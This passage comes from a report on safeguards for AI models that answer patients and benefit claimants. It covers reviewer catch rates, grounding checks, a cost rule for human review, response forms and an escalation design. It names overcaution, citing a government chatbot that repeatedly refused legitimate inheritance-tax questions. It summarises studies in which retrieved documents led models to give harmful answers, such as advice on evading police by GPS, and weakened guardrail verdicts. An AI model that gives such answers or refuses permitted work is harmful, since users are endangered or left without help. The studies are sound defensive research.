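| 60 obvious | 60 | 42 (70%) | 0 |
| 40 subtle | 0 | 8 (20%) | 32 |
| All 100 | 60 | 50 (50%) | 32 |

To find out what review adds, the organisation should therefore test reviewers on errors its guardrail has missed. If reviewers caught about a third of the 40, as doctors did with errors planted in drafted replies, about 27 would still reach users. According to a summary by epocrates, 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Part of that reduction may have come from doing less checking.

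Errors also get past several controls when the controls depend on the same source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant with two similarity checks. Before the model answers, the system compares the question with the retrieved passages and rejects the question if their average similarity is below 0.3. Afterwards, it compares the answer with the same passages and rejects the answer if the similarity is below 0.5. These checks suit the developers' aim of keeping the assistant on the subject of railways. But an answer that repeated an outdated passage would pass the second check, and a reviewer who saw only that passage would probably approve it too.

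A check against a separate source is more useful. For a medicine, the system could compare the dose in the draft with the patient's prescription record. For Carer's Allowance, it could compare the earnings limit with a short table of rates that one named official keeps up to date.

### Retrieval can weaken other safeguards

Adding one control can also change how well another works. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions, such as requests for help with malware, to eleven language models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed near 1%.

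Harmful documents explain only part of the rise. Two models acting as judges found harmful answers in 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time even when the paragraphs were safe. In one example, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade them. Models also added dangerous details from their own training, although they were told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

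A later study suggests that the content of the documents matters more than this implies. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five fairly small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful information correctly.

| Model | No documents | Documents include the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
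|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model gave far more harmful information when the documents contained it. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, three models did no worse than with no documents. Qwen was the main exception. Three automatic safety judges flagged clearly more of its answers with these documents than with none. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, with scores between 0.47 and 0.66, where 1 is complete agreement.

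Both studies used Wikipedia and models that are now old or small, so their rates don't apply directly to a current assistant for patients or benefit claimants. But the danger they found matters for curation. A hospital's library may include the dose at which a medicine becomes toxic. A pharmacist needs that fact, but an assistant should not simply repeat it to someone who may be suicidal. In the later study, Ministral and Qwen gave harmful answers about suicide and self-harm more often when the documents contained the answer.

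Retrieval can also make a refusal less helpful. Phi-4 was asked how a book describes causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it refused and suggested contacting local authorities or support services. With random documents about gardening, it replied only that the documents didn't contain the information. Both replies were safe, but the second would not help a person in distress. An assistant for patients should therefore check for signs of distress before reporting that a search found nothing.

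Retrieved documents can also change a guardrail's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as guardrails on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages in the text the guardrail examined. Adding the passages changed the verdict on about 11% of questions, and on about 8% of answers when the guardrails judged those instead. Most changes were for the worse (72% for questions, and 64% for answers in a hand-checked sample of 150).

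A single passage was enough to change many verdicts. On harmless questions, the passages mostly corrected false alarms, so they seem to push guardrails towards a verdict of "safe" whatever the question. Neither remedy that She and colleagues tried solved the problem. Letting one model reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by only 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the changes on questions were for the worse.

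Many systems avoid this problem because their safety guardrail never sees the passages. But a groundedness check has to see them, so it makes sense to check safety and groundedness separately. Organisations also need to test the whole system. An and colleagues found that most attack prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B alone failed once the model used retrieval, so testing only the model can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

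Claude's catch rate on Medicaid patients' messages was lower when it was given retrieved examples, which may be another case of one control weakening another. But the evidence is weaker here, because Basu and colleagues' confidence intervals overlap for the rates with and without retrieval.

### Counting wrong and misunderstood answers together

Organisations usually report the accuracy of answers separately from users' experience, if they report users' experience at all. They can combine the two by measuring the share of users who are misled, either because the answer was wrong or because they misunderstood a correct one.

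Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and users misunderstand 30% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 users, 50 get a wrong answer and 285 of the other 950 misunderstand a correct one, so 335 users, or 33.5%, are misled.

| Per 1,000 users | Wrong answer | Correct answer, misunderstood | Share misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 285 | 33.5% |
| Half as many wrong answers | 25 | 292.5 | 31.8% |
| Half the rate of misunderstanding | 50 | 142.5 | 19.3% |

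Halving the number of wrong answers helps 17.5 users per 1,000, because some of the people who now get a correct answer misunderstand it. Halving the rate of misunderstanding helps 142.5, about eight times as many. If *e* is the error rate and *m* is the rate of misunderstanding, the share of users misled is *e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*, so halving the larger rate always helps more users, although it may also cost more.

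The 30% is invented. The Oxford trial suggests that a lot can be lost between a chatbot's answer and a user's decision, but it did not measure this rate. The formula also gives every misled user the same weight, whether the mistake costs £3 or a year's allowance, and it assumes that nobody notices a wrong answer. It is still more informative than accuracy alone. The 90% accuracy figure for GOV.UK Chat, for example, doesn't show how many people understood the accurate answers.

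An organisation could estimate the combined figure by asking a sample of users what they decided to do. An adviser who knew all the facts would then judge whether the answer had misled each user. For the carer in Leeds, the adviser would ask whether she accepted the raise and why.

### When to review an answer before release

The share of users misled also helps determine when a person should check an answer first. Let *p* be the chance that an answer would mislead its user, and *H* the size of the harm if it did. Without review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*.

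A reviewer who catches a share *c* of the misleading answers reduces the expected harm to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*. But the organisation then pays for the reviewer's time, *R*, and the user bears the cost of waiting, *D*. Review before release is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *R* + *D*.

If reviewers sometimes make good answers worse, as they did with some of g-AMIE's diagnoses, the harm they add counts against the benefit.

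This example applies the rule to two questions for a benefits office. All the numbers are invented except the £4,500, which is roughly a year's Carer's Allowance.

| | "Is the office open on Friday?" | "Can I accept this pay rise?" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer misleads | 2% | 20% |
| Share the reviewer catches | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of the harm | £10 | £4,500 |
| Expected harm avoided | £0.10 | £450 |
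| Cost of review | £1 | £5 |
| Cost of delay | £0.50 | £20 |
| Review before release? | No | Yes |

In the pay question, the benefit of review is 18 times its cost, so review would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only 20% of misleading answers. It would not be worthwhile if the reviewer caught none, which could happen if the answer depended on the carer's pension contributions and the reviewer couldn't ask about them. The assistant should ask her first. If her reply cut the chance of misleading her from 20% to 8%, it would avoid £540 of expected harm and take a few seconds of her time. Reviewing the improved answer would avoid another £180.

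The organisation could also send the answer at once and correct it later. A correction helps only users who have not yet acted when it arrives, so if *s* is their share, it avoids *p* × *c* × *s* × *H*. Holding the answer for review avoids a further *p* × *c* × (1 − *s*) × *H* but makes everyone wait, so it is better when that extra amount is greater than *D*. For the pay question, if 80% of carers would see a correction in time, holding the answer avoids an extra £90 of expected harm at a delay cost of £20. For a patient who needs eye drops within two hours, the delay may be the greater harm.

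Several parts of the rule depend on the user. A welfare rights adviser is less likely than a tired carer to misread a bare limit, so *p* is lower. A debt of £4,500 does more damage to someone without savings, so *H* is higher. In medicine, the same words can describe very different risks. A severe headache late in pregnancy, for example, can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) presents a system that assesses each message together with the patient's care programme and profile, such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.

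Uncertainty raises *p*, but it doesn't always make review more useful. A reviewer can resolve doubt about which page is current, but if the law itself is unclear, the reviewer may have no better information than the system, in which case *c* is low.

Whether an organisation is held responsible for a wrong answer affects whose losses it counts. Suppose a wrong answer about the pay rise costs the benefits office only £50 in staff time handling a complaint, while the carer bears the £4,500 debt. If the office counts only its own losses, reviewing the answer avoids just £5 of expected harm, which only covers the reviewer's time. A decision like the one against Air Canada makes the user's loss a cost to the organisation too.

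### From the rule to a form of response

Holding an answer for review is only one way to reduce harm. The next table shows when each form of response makes sense.

| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm possible, clear sources | Full answer at once, with occasional audits | Office opening hours |
| The user knows a missing fact that could change the answer | Clarifying question | "Do you pay into a pension?" |
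| The sources cover only part of the question | Partial answer that names the gap | Inheritance tax exemptions, without personal tax planning |
| The answer is clear but easy to misread, and a mistake is costly | Answer that puts the condition or warning first | "You lose the whole payment if you earn a penny over the limit" |
| Acting on a mistake would do little harm before a correction | Answer with an unverified label and the expected time of the check | When to resume reading after surgery |
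| Serious harm possible, a capable reviewer, time to wait | Answer held for review | Whether to accept a pay rise |
| Staff need records or authority that the assistant lacks | Referral, with contact details and a summary to pass on | A disputed overpayment |
| Possible emergency | Approved message at once and an alert to staff | Vomit that looks like coffee grounds |
| The answer would help someone do harm | Refusal, with a source of help if relevant | Instructions for poisoning someone |

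Real questions often fit several rows. The carer might get a clarifying question first and a reviewed answer later. When the choice is unclear, an assistant could follow the labelling instructions in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026). Under these instructions, people labelling patients' messages go by the most serious symptom and, if torn between two neighbouring levels of urgency, choose the higher one. If facts are missing, they choose the safest reasonable level and mark the message as lacking information. An assistant could ask a question whenever it applies that mark. But always choosing the higher level creates more work for staff, so a service with few clinicians would have to use this approach sparingly.

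Guardrails usually block a message or let it through, but they can also help the model to answer carefully. In Huang, Zhuang and colleagues' *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a guardrail attaches a short note about risk to the user's question, and the main model uses both to answer. The guardrail handled 95% of harmless questions correctly, compared with 57% for Llama Guard 3, a standard guardrail. But it recognised only 86% of harmful questions, compared with 96% for Llama Guard 3.

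This seems a good trade for questions like the one about inheritance tax, which GOV.UK Chat refused repeatedly. A note such as "explain the exemptions but do not plan this person's estate" could have produced a useful partial answer. The extra misses matter more for a request that could get someone killed, and the model may not follow the note. A service could therefore keep firm blocks for a few dangerous subjects and use notes elsewhere.

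Choosing a response by risk also requires a good estimate of the risk. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for companies whose staff might paste secrets into a chatbot. The guardrail blocks high-risk messages, warns the user about medium-risk ones and removes the sensitive words from low-risk ones. The paper's summary gives a false alarm rate below 12%, but in the paper's test on invented workplace messages, the guardrail flagged 78.6% of the safe ones and missed about a third of the unsafe ones. A simple pattern search caught just as many unsafe messages and flagged only half of the safe ones.

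### An architecture for escalation

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose a detailed way to choose which answers a person should check. Their example is a system that writes medication instructions after a consultation, including for people with cognitive disabilities or low vision.

Automatic checks score how readable the text is, how closely its meaning matches the source and how consistent its facts are with the source. A person must review the text before release if a score falls below its threshold, the text contains critical safety information or the system is very uncertain. For example, a contradiction with the prescribed dose, a missing warning or language too difficult for the patient would trigger review.

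Medical experts then check safety, accessibility specialists check whether the format suits the patient, and users rate how easy the text is to understand. Supervisors watch for trends, such as a rise in escalations, and adjust the thresholds, but they don't read every text. The system logs each decision with its reasons, so staff can use the corrections to improve the system's instructions and rules.

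This design covers both information quality and interaction quality, since it can stop a text for hard language as well as for a wrong dose. It also checks the text against structured prescription data, which is better than checking it against passages that may be wrong. However, Jerry and colleagues have not tested it with users, and they acknowledge that they still need to find out how well the automatic scores match people's judgements. For example, "The limit is £204 a week" could easily get a good readability score because it is short and simple, but it misled the carer in Leeds.

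The architecture also doesn't specify where to set the thresholds. The rule for review suggests that a person should check a text when its chance of misleading the user is greater than (*R* + *D*) / (*c* × *H*). With the invented numbers above, that threshold is 30% for the question about opening hours and about 1.1% for the pay rise. A single threshold for both would waste reviewers' time or let serious mistakes through.

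### Objections to the rule

Critics could reasonably object that nobody knows these costs. Even the effort of reviewing drafts, which should be the easiest to measure, is uncertain. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message but warns that the mental effort of reviewing them may cancel out the saving. The costs also change as the system does. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the share of drafts used by staff at the New York health system rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions.

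Rough estimates are often good enough, though, because the rule depends only on which side is larger. In the pay rise example, the estimate of harm could be ten times too high and review would still be worthwhile. When the two sides are close, a mistake in the estimate matters less on average, because the organisation loses little by making the wrong choice. Mistakes are dangerous when the organisation has badly underestimated a rare, severe harm.

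It is also hard to estimate how likely a particular answer is to mislead. An organisation might use the model's confidence, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. But *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns, "Self-consistency is not equivalent to truth". A model that has retrieved an outdated page may well give the same wrong limit five times.

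Separate risk scores can also be poor, as they were for the Medicaid patients' messages. In Basu and colleagues' setup, the three frontier models gave only a yes or no, so there was no score to set a threshold on.

Auditing past answers is usually a safer way to estimate the risk for a type of question. If 10 of 200 audited answers about earnings limits misled people, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the 1.1% threshold for the pay question. The audit won't identify which new answers are misleading, so the organisation would have to review every answer of that type or find a way to reduce the risk for all of them.

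Finally, some duties don't depend on a calculation of costs. If the law reserves diagnosis for a licensed professional, a hospital can't let an assistant diagnose patients just to save money on review. Measuring harm in money can also be unfair, because a wrong answer that costs a poor person £200 may do more damage than one that costs a rich person £2,000. In mental health, Olisaeloka and colleagues say that guidance from the World Health Organization and the British government is converging on the minimum expectations that chatbots detect signs of a crisis, respond according to the risk, avoid encouraging dependence and pass people at high risk to a human or an emergency service. An organisation should meet such duties first and use the rule only to choose among the responses those duties allow.
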